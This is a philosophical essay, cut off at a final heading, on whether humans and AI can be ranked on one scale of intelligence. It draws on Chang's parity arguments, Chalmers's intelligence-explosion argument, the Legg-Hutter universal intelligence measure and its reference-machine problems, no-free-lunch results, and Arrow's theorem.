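The philosopher of mind Tim Crane thinks it is a mistake to look for a quantity of intelligence. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". To call someone intelligent is to judge how well they have thought or acted, and that judgement depends on the context. Intelligence is not an ingredient of thought, since people can think without thinking intelligently. Someone who is poor at mathematics but quick to see what is upsetting a colleague has emotional intelligence, and Crane doubts that anyone will discover a deep psychological nature behind that. He thinks equating intelligence with performance on IQ tests is a narrow stipulation. He concludes that there is no scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom.

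Evaluative words can have scales, however. "Plays chess well" is an evaluation, yet chess federations give players numerical ratings that predict fairly accurately who will beat whom. Ratings work because the rules of chess settle what counts as playing well. Nothing settles what counts as thinking well in general, and the kind of thinking that counts in a mathematics exam may be of little use in other settings, such as a funeral. Crane's case is therefore stronger if it relies on the standard for thinking well changing with context, rather than on the word "intelligent" being evaluative.

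Crane's view also leaves room for measuring particular abilities, because he accepts that there are real questions about what people's cognitive capacities are. This idea is central to the philosopher Paul Dumouchel's position. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019), he denies that there is a universal scale for human and artificial intelligence but says we can still compare them, as long as we remember that such comparisons are "always local and partial". A program may detect a cancer as accurately as a trained doctor, or recognise cats in pictures more often than the average person, but neither result measures intelligence as a whole. Dumouchel thinks that IQ tests make intelligence look like a thing that people have more or less of, because they condense loosely related abilities into one number.

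Dumouchel also calls "Can artificial intelligence surpass us?" a badly formed question, because the answer is obviously yes. We build such systems to calculate faster and detect smaller changes than we can. But the answer is obvious only if "surpass" means doing better at something. Whether a machine could do better at everything, or nearly everything, is a clear question with no obvious answer, and one could answer it by making enough of his local comparisons.

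### The slightly better chess player

A strong chess player and a good novelist may both strike us as highly intelligent, with neither ahead of the other. It is tempting to call them equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang examines a way of testing that idea, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, names the "Small-Improvement Argument" and credits to Ronald de Sousa. For the player and the novelist, it goes like this:

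1. The player is neither more nor less intelligent than the novelist.
2. A slightly improved version of the player would be more intelligent than the player is now.
3. The improved player would still not be more intelligent than the novelist.

It follows that the player and the novelist were not equally intelligent. If they had been, anyone more intelligent than one would also have been more intelligent than the other. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, makes the same argument about the creative genius of Mozart and Michelangelo, using a slightly better "Mozart+" who is still not better than Michelangelo.

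The improvement has to be in intelligence. If the player learns another opening by heart, he may win more games without becoming more intelligent, and then premise 2 is false. Seeing further ahead in unfamiliar positions is a better candidate. Chang insists that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which we compare things, and that it has to stay the same throughout the argument. The argument therefore can't use "better at chess" in premise 2 and "more intelligent" in premise 3.

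The other two premises rest on intuition, which could be a result of ignorance, since the novelist may be slightly more intelligent without our being able to tell. Chang answers with the example of someone who finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. This person can't be mistaken, because people are authorities on what tastes better to them. But they are not authorities on who is more intelligent, so Chang's answer doesn't apply to intelligence.

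Another of Chang's examples comes closer. An appointments committee has to decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her writing so far. The members read everything, argue about it, consult experts around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang says the members then have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is.

A doubter might compare the committee to people judging two heaps of gravel by eye. They could agree that neither heap looks heavier, add a pebble to one, and still agree. Yet the heaps would have a definite order by weight, which a pair of scales would reveal. The small-improvement argument works for intelligence only if no measurement could rank the player and the novelist in the same way. Someone who already believes in an undiscovered quantity of intelligence will think premises 1 and 3 just reflect the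 limits of human judgement.

### Vagueness and parity

Vagueness could explain the same intuition. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald because the word "bald" has no exact boundary, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. "More intelligent than" may be inexact in the same way.

Suppose that intelligence consisted only of solving problems and understanding people, and that ordinary usage told us only that the weight on problem-solving, *w*, was between 45% and 55%. The novelist scores 4 for solving problems and 8 for understanding people, and the player scores *x* and 4. The player's total is *xw* + 4(1 − *w*) and the novelist's is 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), so the player is ahead when *w* is greater than 4/*x*.

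| Player's score for problem-solving | Weight above which the player leads | Share of the permitted weights that put the player ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | None |
| 8 | 50% | Half |
| 8.5 | 47% | About four fifths |
| 9 | 44% | All |

With a score of 8, the player is neither definitely more intelligent than the novelist nor definitely less. Raising the score by half a mark would not change this, as in premise 3, but raising it by a full mark would make the player definitely more intelligent.

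Each permitted weighting gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning and ranks everyone in a single order, with ties allowed. So on every precise meaning, either a human or an AI is more intelligent or they are level, even though it is indefinite which of these is true. A believer in the linear model can accept this, because the model requires only that intelligent beings fall on one line "at least roughly". Someone who thinks the human and the AI are incomparable has to make the stronger claim that it is false that either is ahead and also false that they are level.

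The philosopher John Broome argues for vagueness in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*. He writes about which of two options is better, but presents two of his considerations as applying to comparisons generally. One is that the undecided zone seems to have degrees. As the player's score rises from 7 to 9, his standing relative to the novelist seems to rise steadily too. Vagueness accounts for this because more and more of the permitted readings put him ahead. If there were instead a range of scores where it was definitely false that either was ahead, an improvement within that range would seem to leave his standing unchanged. Broome treats this as evidence rather than proof, since degrees might have some other source.

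Broome's other consideration has held up less well. He once proposed that if A is definitely not ahead of B, but it is unsettled whether B is ahead of A, then B is definitely ahead. Luke Elson gave a counterexample based on his own holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to all others, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. Broome's principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts that his principle is not true in every case.

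Chang believes that vagueness is the wrong explanation and that some such pairs are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that no single step could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Chang calls a pair incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them. If the word means only that none of the three usual relations holds, pairs on a par are incomparable too.

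The reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grain after grain eventually does. Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so we still have a natural number however often we add 1. She also accepts that her argument fails where strengths in one respect cannot offset weaknesses in another. If we compare by dominance alone, someone with scores of 9 and 10 is incomparable with someone who has 10 and 9, but one more mark on the first score would put the first person ahead with 10 and 10. So whether the player and the novelist are on a par depends on whether greater insight into problems can offset less insight into people, which is again the question of common units.

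None of these explanations settles how many pairs of minds are affected. If ordinary usage allowed problem-solving to have anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight, the player would need a score above 13 to be definitely ahead of the novelist, which is impossible on a ten-point test. If the range were 49% to 51%, a score above about 8.2 would be enough. The small-improvement argument is therefore compatible both with a nearly complete ranking and with one that leaves out most of the pairs people care about.

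It does give another reason to doubt that AI will draw exactly level with human beings on a particular day. Suppose a new model seems neither more nor less intelligent than an ordinary adult, and its makers then improve it just enough to solve one more olympiad problem. Few people would say it had now overtaken the adult. More likely, a series of models, perhaps a long one, will be neither behind us, level with us, nor ahead of us.

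### Superintelligence without a scale

Crane says that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence because there is no scale of intelligence. But Bostrom defines superintelligence as exceeding humans in "virtually all domains", which is close to dominance. This requires only comparisons within each domain, which Crane and Dumouchel allow, and not a total score. Even where Bostrom writes as if intelligence lay on a single line, his claims often don't require one. For example, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he says that the best AI of 2014 was below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Such a claim can be true even if people disagree about which metric is best, as long as the reasonable metrics give the same ranking in that case.

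"Virtually all" brings back part of the difficulty, because someone has to count the domains. A machine might beat people in 19 of 20 domains, or 95%, and lose only in manual skill. If a critic divides manual skill into 20 separate crafts and the machine loses in all of them, it wins in only 19 of 39 domains, which is less than half. Good's definition avoids the counting because it requires the machine to win at everything, but it is much harder to satisfy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. That forecast could turn out false even if they are right that no scale exists.

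Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied the no-scale objection on April Fools' Day by applying it to size in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. They ask whether "human-level largeness" means height, volume, weight, or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They argue that there are infinitely many metrics, and that people who predict machines larger than humans have no particular one in mind. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", and conclude that future machines will surely be larger than us on some metrics and smaller on others, as machines are today.

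Having many ways to measure a quality does not show that nothing can come out ahead on all of them. A cargo ship is larger than a person by any sensible measure, so we can call it larger without choosing between height and weight.

The parody also doesn't support a single scale, because size doesn't have one. A long ladder is taller than a man but weighs much less, and nobody needs to decide which is larger. Size does have a property that intelligence may lack. If we enlarge an object without changing its shape, every ordinary measure of its size goes up. A machine one metre tall that weighs 30 kilograms would weigh about 100 kilograms at one and a half times the height, making it heavier than most people but shorter. At twice the height it would weigh 240 kilograms and be both taller and heavier than nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether any way of enlarging an AI system would raise all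 its abilities together, and the parody provides no evidence on this.

Chalmers, the philosopher at the top of Crane's imaginary scale, wrote a careful defence of Good's intelligence explosion that tries to do without a general measure. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins by assuming that there is one. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which presupposes distances as well as an order. He then drops the assumption and restates the argument with two specific capacities, *G* and *H*, and three conditions:

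1. *G* amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*.
2. We can create systems with more *G* than we have.
3. *H* is a capacity we care about, and large enough increases in *G* always bring certain small increases in *H*.

*G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and it can build a better one still, then *G* will keep growing unless something intervenes, and *H* will grow with it. The two capacities only have to increase together in one type of system we can build, not in all minds. Chalmers adds that other capacities might not follow, and he finds the argument more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

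This answers much of the no-scale objection. Someone who agrees with everything Crane says about intelligence could still worry about an explosion in the capacity to design weapons. But Chalmers's "proportionate" increases still require a scale for *G* with meaningful units, and programming ability is itself a bundle of skills. The units affect the outcome. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, *G* passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on (a possibility Chalmers mentions), *G* never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticizes growth assumptions like these, not the idea of a scale.

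### Temperature and horsepower

A defender of one scale can reply more boldly that science has turned vague comparisons into quantities before. People could tell hot from cold long before they could measure temperature. The makers of early thermometers marked two fixed points, such as the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at the fixed points but disagreed in between, because liquids expand at different rates. A philosopher of the time could have argued that any choice of liquid was arbitrary, so there was no single quantity to measure. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Perhaps today's intelligence tests are like those early thermometers, and we don't yet have the theory needed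 to define a single scale.

This possibility is the best reason not to treat the conceptual case against a scale as final. But early thermometers disagreed mainly about the distances between temperatures, while tests of minds often disagree about the order. A water thermometer, though, would rank some temperatures wrongly, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees Celsius. People could tell that the fault lay with the water because other instruments agreed with one another, and because heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder when they touch. Intelligence has no known equivalent of that heat flow. The closest is a direct contest, but the winner may change when the contest changes from chess to persuasion.

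Horsepower owes more to convention. James Watt wanted to tell customers how many horses a steam engine would replace, and he settled on 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute as the power of one horse, though he could have chosen another figure. Multiplying weight by height was more important, and it was not arbitrary. Raising 100 pounds by 10 feet takes the same work as raising 10 pounds by 100 feet, and a system of pulleys can convert one task into the other. We can therefore measure lifting heavy things and lifting things high on the same scale. We know of no similar way to convert skill with numbers into skill with people.

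People could still agree on weights for convenience, and the resulting number might be very useful. Horsepower, for example, is useful to anyone buying an engine, but it measures only the work that engines and horses both do, not a horse's other abilities, such as finding food and reproducing. Similarly, a scale of intelligence based on agreed weights could support the claim that people score lower than AI on the tasks its designers chose. To call human cognition inferior without qualification, one would also need a reason to think that those tasks are the ones that matter.

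### From a lower score to lower worth

Some objections to ranking people below machines have little to do with measurement. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being more than human, and fears that blurring the two leads people to undervalue their own agency.

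Garfinkel and colleagues had parodied an argument that sounds similar to Vallor's. They wrote that even if machines became physically large, there would remain a "more meaningful" sense of the word, as in "larger than life", that could never apply to them. The parody would be a fair criticism of anyone who used consciousness or empathy to deny that machines could outperform us. Vallor's argument is different. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and need better governance, but she objects that "superhuman" turns a claim about performance into a claim about what kind of being is higher.

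As a defence of human worth, though, her argument depends on AI having no inner life. She was confident of this in 2024, but philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires, and future systems may differ from the ones she had in mind. Another defence, that lower ability doesn't imply lower worth, works whether or not AI has an inner life. Most people already accept this about human beings. A child scores below an adult on almost any test of reasoning, and we don't conclude that the child matters less.

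The philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how equal worth can rest on a capacity that people have in different amounts. In the same way, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre than others. If moral worth depends only on having a capacity, or on having enough of it, then having more makes no difference. Anyone who holds that greater intelligence confers greater worth has to reject this account.

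A higher score is more plausibly relevant to authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Linda Zagzebski applied a similar test to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if people have good reason to think they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out themselves, that person's belief should replace their own reasoning on the matter rather than just count as one more consideration.

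Raz and Zagzebski had human authorities in mind, but a defender of AI as an epistemic authority can adapt their test. The test depends on reliability, and we already rely on calculators without supposing that they have beliefs. On this view, someone who follows a more reliable system only when they already agree with it, or who refuses to defer out of pride in human judgement, will be wrong more often than if they deferred.

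The argument supports deference one subject at a time, and it is harder to apply when the AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and an AI system is right 90% of the time. The person should defer if that is all anyone knows. But if the system's errors are concentrated, so that it is right only half the time on one tenth of the questions, a person who recognises those questions, answers them unaided and defers on the rest will be right 92% of the time. Someone who picks the wrong tenth to answer alone will be right only about 88% of the time, which is worse than always deferring. How far to defer therefore depends on knowing where the system fails. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that this is harder to know with a strange intelligence than with a familiar one, because its mistakes aren't where our experience of other people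 would lead us to expect them.

Being right about a subject also does not entitle someone to make decisions about it. A doctor may know far better than a patient what an operation would do, but the patient may still refuse it. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), warned against inferring political authority from expertise, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Dumouchel adds that people have a stake in what they know. Each of us lives in one body in one place, bears the consequences of acting on a mistake, and can be blamed or punished for it. Present AI systems have no such stake when they recognise a face or diagnose a disease. Dumouchel attributes this to how we chose to build them and leaves open whether future systems will be different. For now, a hospital that finds a program's diagnoses more accurate than its doctors' has good reason to follow them, and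 equally good reason to keep a doctor who must answer for what happens to the patient.

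## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and the theorems that limit them

To give minds an overall score, we need a list of tasks and a weight for each, and neither ordinary usage nor convenience settles what these should be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took both from the theory of computation. Their list contains every environment that a computer program can describe, and environments that can be described by shorter programs get more weight. The resulting formula gives a number to every possible agent, including people, animals and machines, so it is the strongest formal case for a single scale.

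### A number for every agent

Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a player who noticed that the coins were biased might change the guess.

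The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every computable environment *μ*.

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

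There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making predictions and choices with missing data, supports linking intelligence to success in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

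The formula ranks some simple agents much as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. A basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, and a version that remembers one step further back does better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

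Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They suggested that a person's score might be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Testing an agent on a sample of environments could give an estimate, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is not straightforward to build a practical test this way. The formula therefore puts people and AI systems in a definite order, but we do not know what that order is.

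Unlike bounded optimality, the scale ignores the resources an agent uses, so a gigantic lookup table scores the same as a clever algorithm that behaves identically. Another designer might have chosen differently, but Legg and Hutter defend the choice by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

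Patience is harder to score. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided a separate setting for how much early rewards count by limiting the total reward in each environment to 1. This makes the timing of rewards part of each environment's description, so the weights on environments also determine how much patience counts.

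### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess environment might take a few characters in a language with a built-in chess command and several pages in another. Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) with its own language. The choice of machine makes only a limited difference to *K* itself. A fixed translator program of *c* bits lets one machine run programs written for another, so switching machines raises *K* by at most *c* bits.

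However, *c* extra bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. A translator of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, could change the weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Changing the lengths of the shortest programs by two bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose H is a person, M is a machine, and only two environments count. H scores 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2, while M scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. H's weighted total is then 0.9/8 + 0.3/32, or about 0.122, and M's is 0.075. A different reference machine could swap the lengths, which would lower H's total to about 0.066 and raise M's to about 0.113.

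| Program lengths for environments 1 and 2 | Weights | H's score | M's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 5 bits | 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| 4 bits and 4 bits | 1/16 and 1/16 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 5 bits and 3 bits | 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.066 | 0.113 |

H and M each earn 1.2 in total, so the order depends entirely on which environment has the shorter program.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple, but they did not prove it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how large the effect can be if there is no restriction on the choice. For any reference machine and any margin, however small, they prove the following:

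1. AIXI can score within that margin of the lowest possible score, if its builder designs it for a suitably chosen different machine.
2. AIXI designed for the original machine can score almost 0 when an examiner uses a different machine, even though the best agents then score almost 1.
3. Any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores within that margin of the maximum on some machine.

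To show that AIXI can score almost 0, Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that, after the first action, gives no reward to any agent that made the same first action as AIXI and full reward forever to every other agent. If this environment gets 99% of the total weight and the remaining 1% is shared among all environments as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

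The proof that any computable agent can rank near the top uses what Leike and Hutter call a "dogmatic" set of weights. These weights heavily favor an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI with these weights will follow that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, so will AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

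*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* defines the score explicitly in terms of the examiner's weights. An agent gets the maximum score exactly when its behaviour is optimal given those weights, so the scale partly measures how well the agent's initial expectations match the examiner's.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, a comparison that needs no weights. If two agents would ever act differently, we can describe an environment that leads them to that point and then rewards only one of the two actions. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environments. Dominance can rank agents only on a shorter list of tasks that somebody has chosen. This doesn't rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine, because his definition requires it to beat people only at human intellectual activities.

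### Looking for a natural machine

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and a defender of universal intelligence can hope for a more natural one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting how many internal states and symbols the machine may use. Leike and Hutter describe another attempt, by Markus Müller. He supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones, and looked for a set of probabilities that would stay the same as the process continued. The machines with the highest probabilities might then count as the most natural, but Müller found that no such set of probabilities exists.

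Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. We would then have to choose the standard, and some bad machines would still qualify. If AIXI abandons the dogmatic policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the full reward, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but that description can be very short, as it is for "do nothing".

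Short translators limit how much a change of reference machine can affect a ranking. If the translators between two machines are both *c* bits long, no environment's weight can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. H's total is the sum of its advantages in the environments where it does better, each multiplied by the environment's weight, and M's total is the same sum for the environments where M does better. H is certain to stay ahead if its total is more than 4<sup>*c*</sup> times M's. In the example above it is exactly 4 times as large, which is why changing each program by one bit makes H and M level. With translators of 100 bits, H's total would have to be more than 10<sup>60</sup> times M's. That condition is far too strict to be useful, but it describes the worst case, and the weights from two ordinary machines might differ much less. These theorems don't rule out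 that all simple reference machines would rank people and AI the same way.

Even an agreed reference machine would not satisfy a pluralist. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that adding up weighted rewards assumes the environments are commensurable, so that a reward of 0.3 for comforting a friend means the same as a reward of 0.3 for solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter make this assumption when they describe every goal as a number, before they choose a reference machine.

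### No free lunch

Giving every problem the same weight would avoid the choice of a reference machine. This is impossible for an infinite list of problems, but it can be done for finite search problems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems of this kind, weighted equally, as long as neither method looks in the same place twice.

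Three boxes in a row may each contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the left box first and another opens the middle one. Each finds a prize on the first try in four of the eight arrangements. The result doesn't help either searcher choose the next box, because each remaining box contains a prize in half of the arrangements still possible.

If there are always two prizes, in neighbouring boxes, only two arrangements are possible. The searcher who starts in the middle always finds a prize immediately, while the one who starts on the left does so only half the time. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, with equal weights, all methods tie over a set of problems only if shuffling the locations in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Here, shuffling the boxes could put the prizes at the two ends, which the rule about neighbours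 forbids. If we allowed that third arrangement, each box would hold a prize in two cases out of three, and the searchers would tie again.

Legg and Hutter mention a critic, Edmonds, who argues from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. They correctly reply that the theorems don't apply, because their formula does not weight environments equally. There is also little reason to think that equal weights describe the actual world. With 100 boxes there are 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements, and fewer than one in a thousand has a program shorter than 90 bits, because there are fewer than 2<sup>90</sup> such programs. So nearly all the arrangements in the average have almost no pattern to find, whereas the actual world has plenty. Nearby places, for example, tend to have similar weather.

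The theorems also give little support to the view that minds are incomparable. If all environments are weighted equally, a person, a machine and someone guessing at random score exactly the same, so they are comparable but tied. The theorems do support the weaker criticism that a general ranking must assume something about which problems agents meet, because one agent outperforms another only by suiting those problems better. Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments, those a short program can describe, matter most. Someone interested in human life might weight environments by how often people meet them. That might produce a very different ranking, because a kitchen or a family argument would take an extremely long program to describe.

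### Combining several rankings into one

Weights are useful only if scores on different tasks are in units we can add, but often we know only which agent does better at each task. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine voters' rankings of candidates into a single ranking. His theorem applies to intelligence if we treat abilities as the voters and agents as the candidates.

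Suppose that there are at least three agents and a finite number of abilities, two or more, and that each ability ranks the agents. We want a rule that produces an overall ranking with no gaps or cycles and meets four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- An agent that ranks above another on every ability also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two agents depends only on how the abilities rank those two, and not on how other agents do.
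- No single ability always determines the overall order, whatever the others show.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining separate rankings into one can meet all of these conditions. Majority rule, for instance, can produce a cycle. If the order is X, Y, Z for reasoning, Y, Z, X for language, and Z, X, Y for dealing with people, then X beats Y on two of the three abilities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

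Adding up places avoids cycles but breaks the condition about other agents. Suppose four agents take three tests, each awarding 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. A comes first and B second on two of the tests, and B comes first on the third. If A comes last on the third test, behind C and D, B wins overall by 7 points to 6. If C and D do worse on that test and A comes second, A wins by 8 to 7. The overall order of A and B has changed, even though their order on each test has not. A ranking of AI models by average place could change in the same way when other models are added.

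Linguists and philosophers face a similar problem with multidimensional adjectives, such as "healthy" and "intelligent", which depend on several respects. Galit Sassoon noted in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (2013) that these adjectives combine their respects in different ways. A person normally has to be healthy in every relevant respect to count as healthy, but one illness is enough to count as sick. In *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2024), Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden treat combining separate respects into an overall comparison as an aggregation problem and apply tools from social choice theory, the field Arrow founded.

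Arrow's conditions leave out the sizes of differences and use only rankings, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that there is no such thing as being more intelligent. If it did, it would show the same about being healthier, yet a marathon runner with a cold is plainly healthier than an intensive care patient without one. We judge this by the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings.

Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring each ability on its own interval scale, with its own zero and unit, is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. If the abilities share a unit, we can add up each agent's scores. The totals give a complete order in which the comparison between any two agents depends only on their own scores.

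Another solution is to use ratio scales and multiply the marks, which requires true zeros but no shared unit. In the earlier example, P scored 8 and 6, and Q scored 5 and 9, so their products are 48 and 45. If we halve the unit of the first test, its marks double and the products become 96 and 90, so P is still ahead. But if the zeros are arbitrary, we may add 10 to both marks on the first test, and then Q leads by 135 to 108. Even with true zeros, multiplying the plain marks assumes that a 10% gain in one ability is worth a 10% gain in another, and someone has to decide whether it is.

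Arrow's theorem also requires the rule for combining rankings to work for every possible combination, which a measure of intelligence may not need to do. If agents who do well at one task nearly always do well at the others, the rankings will mostly agree and difficult combinations will be rare.

### When environments vote

Arrow's theorem applies only to a finite number of voters. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses the infinite case to compare agents without giving them numbers. He treats environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. To decide an election, he needs to know which sets of environments count as a winning bloc. An "electorate" is an infinite list of environments together with a collection of winning blocs that follows these rules:

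- The empty set never wins, and adding environments to a winning bloc never makes it lose.
- Of any set of environments and the set of all the others, one wins.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

Mathematicians call such a collection an ultrafilter. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B, according to an electorate, if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. Alexander proves that every electorate ranks all agents in a single order, with ties. For any A and B, the environments divide into those where A earns more, those where B earns more and those where they earn the same, and exactly one of these groups is a winning bloc. The order also has no cycles. If A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, A beats C on the environments common to both, which also form a winning bloc.

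So a total order is possible even when all we know is which agent did better in each environment. But there are many electorates, and they can rank the same agents differently. Suppose A does better in every environment whose first observation is an even number, and B does better in all the others. A is more intelligent under the electorates where the even environments win, and B is more intelligent under the rest. For any two agents that would ever act differently, we can construct an electorate that favours either one by choosing environments that reward its behaviour.

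In some electorates, a single environment is a winning bloc by itself. That environment is a dictator, and the comparison reduces to one test. Electorates without a dictator exist, but nobody can use them in practice because it is impossible to write down a concrete example.

The method also ignores how much better one agent does, so earning 10,000 more than a rival in some environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times as large, so the size of a reward has no fixed meaning. He also proves that if an agent uses its observations to choose whether to behave like A or like B, it is exactly as intelligent as one of them. Oddly, an agent that switched between two specialists' methods, and so matched the better one in every environment, would therefore not rank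 above both. Alexander calls his comparators a "rather monolithic approximation" of real intelligence.

He also says that his definition is not really appropriate for human beings, because it assumes agents that do not change from one environment to the next. He has in mind a general-purpose AI with well-defined tasks. Even for such a machine, the ranking may depend on the comparer's attitude to risk. If environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops once it has earned a certain amount of reward will do better than one that continues in some environments and worse in others.

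### A test based on compression

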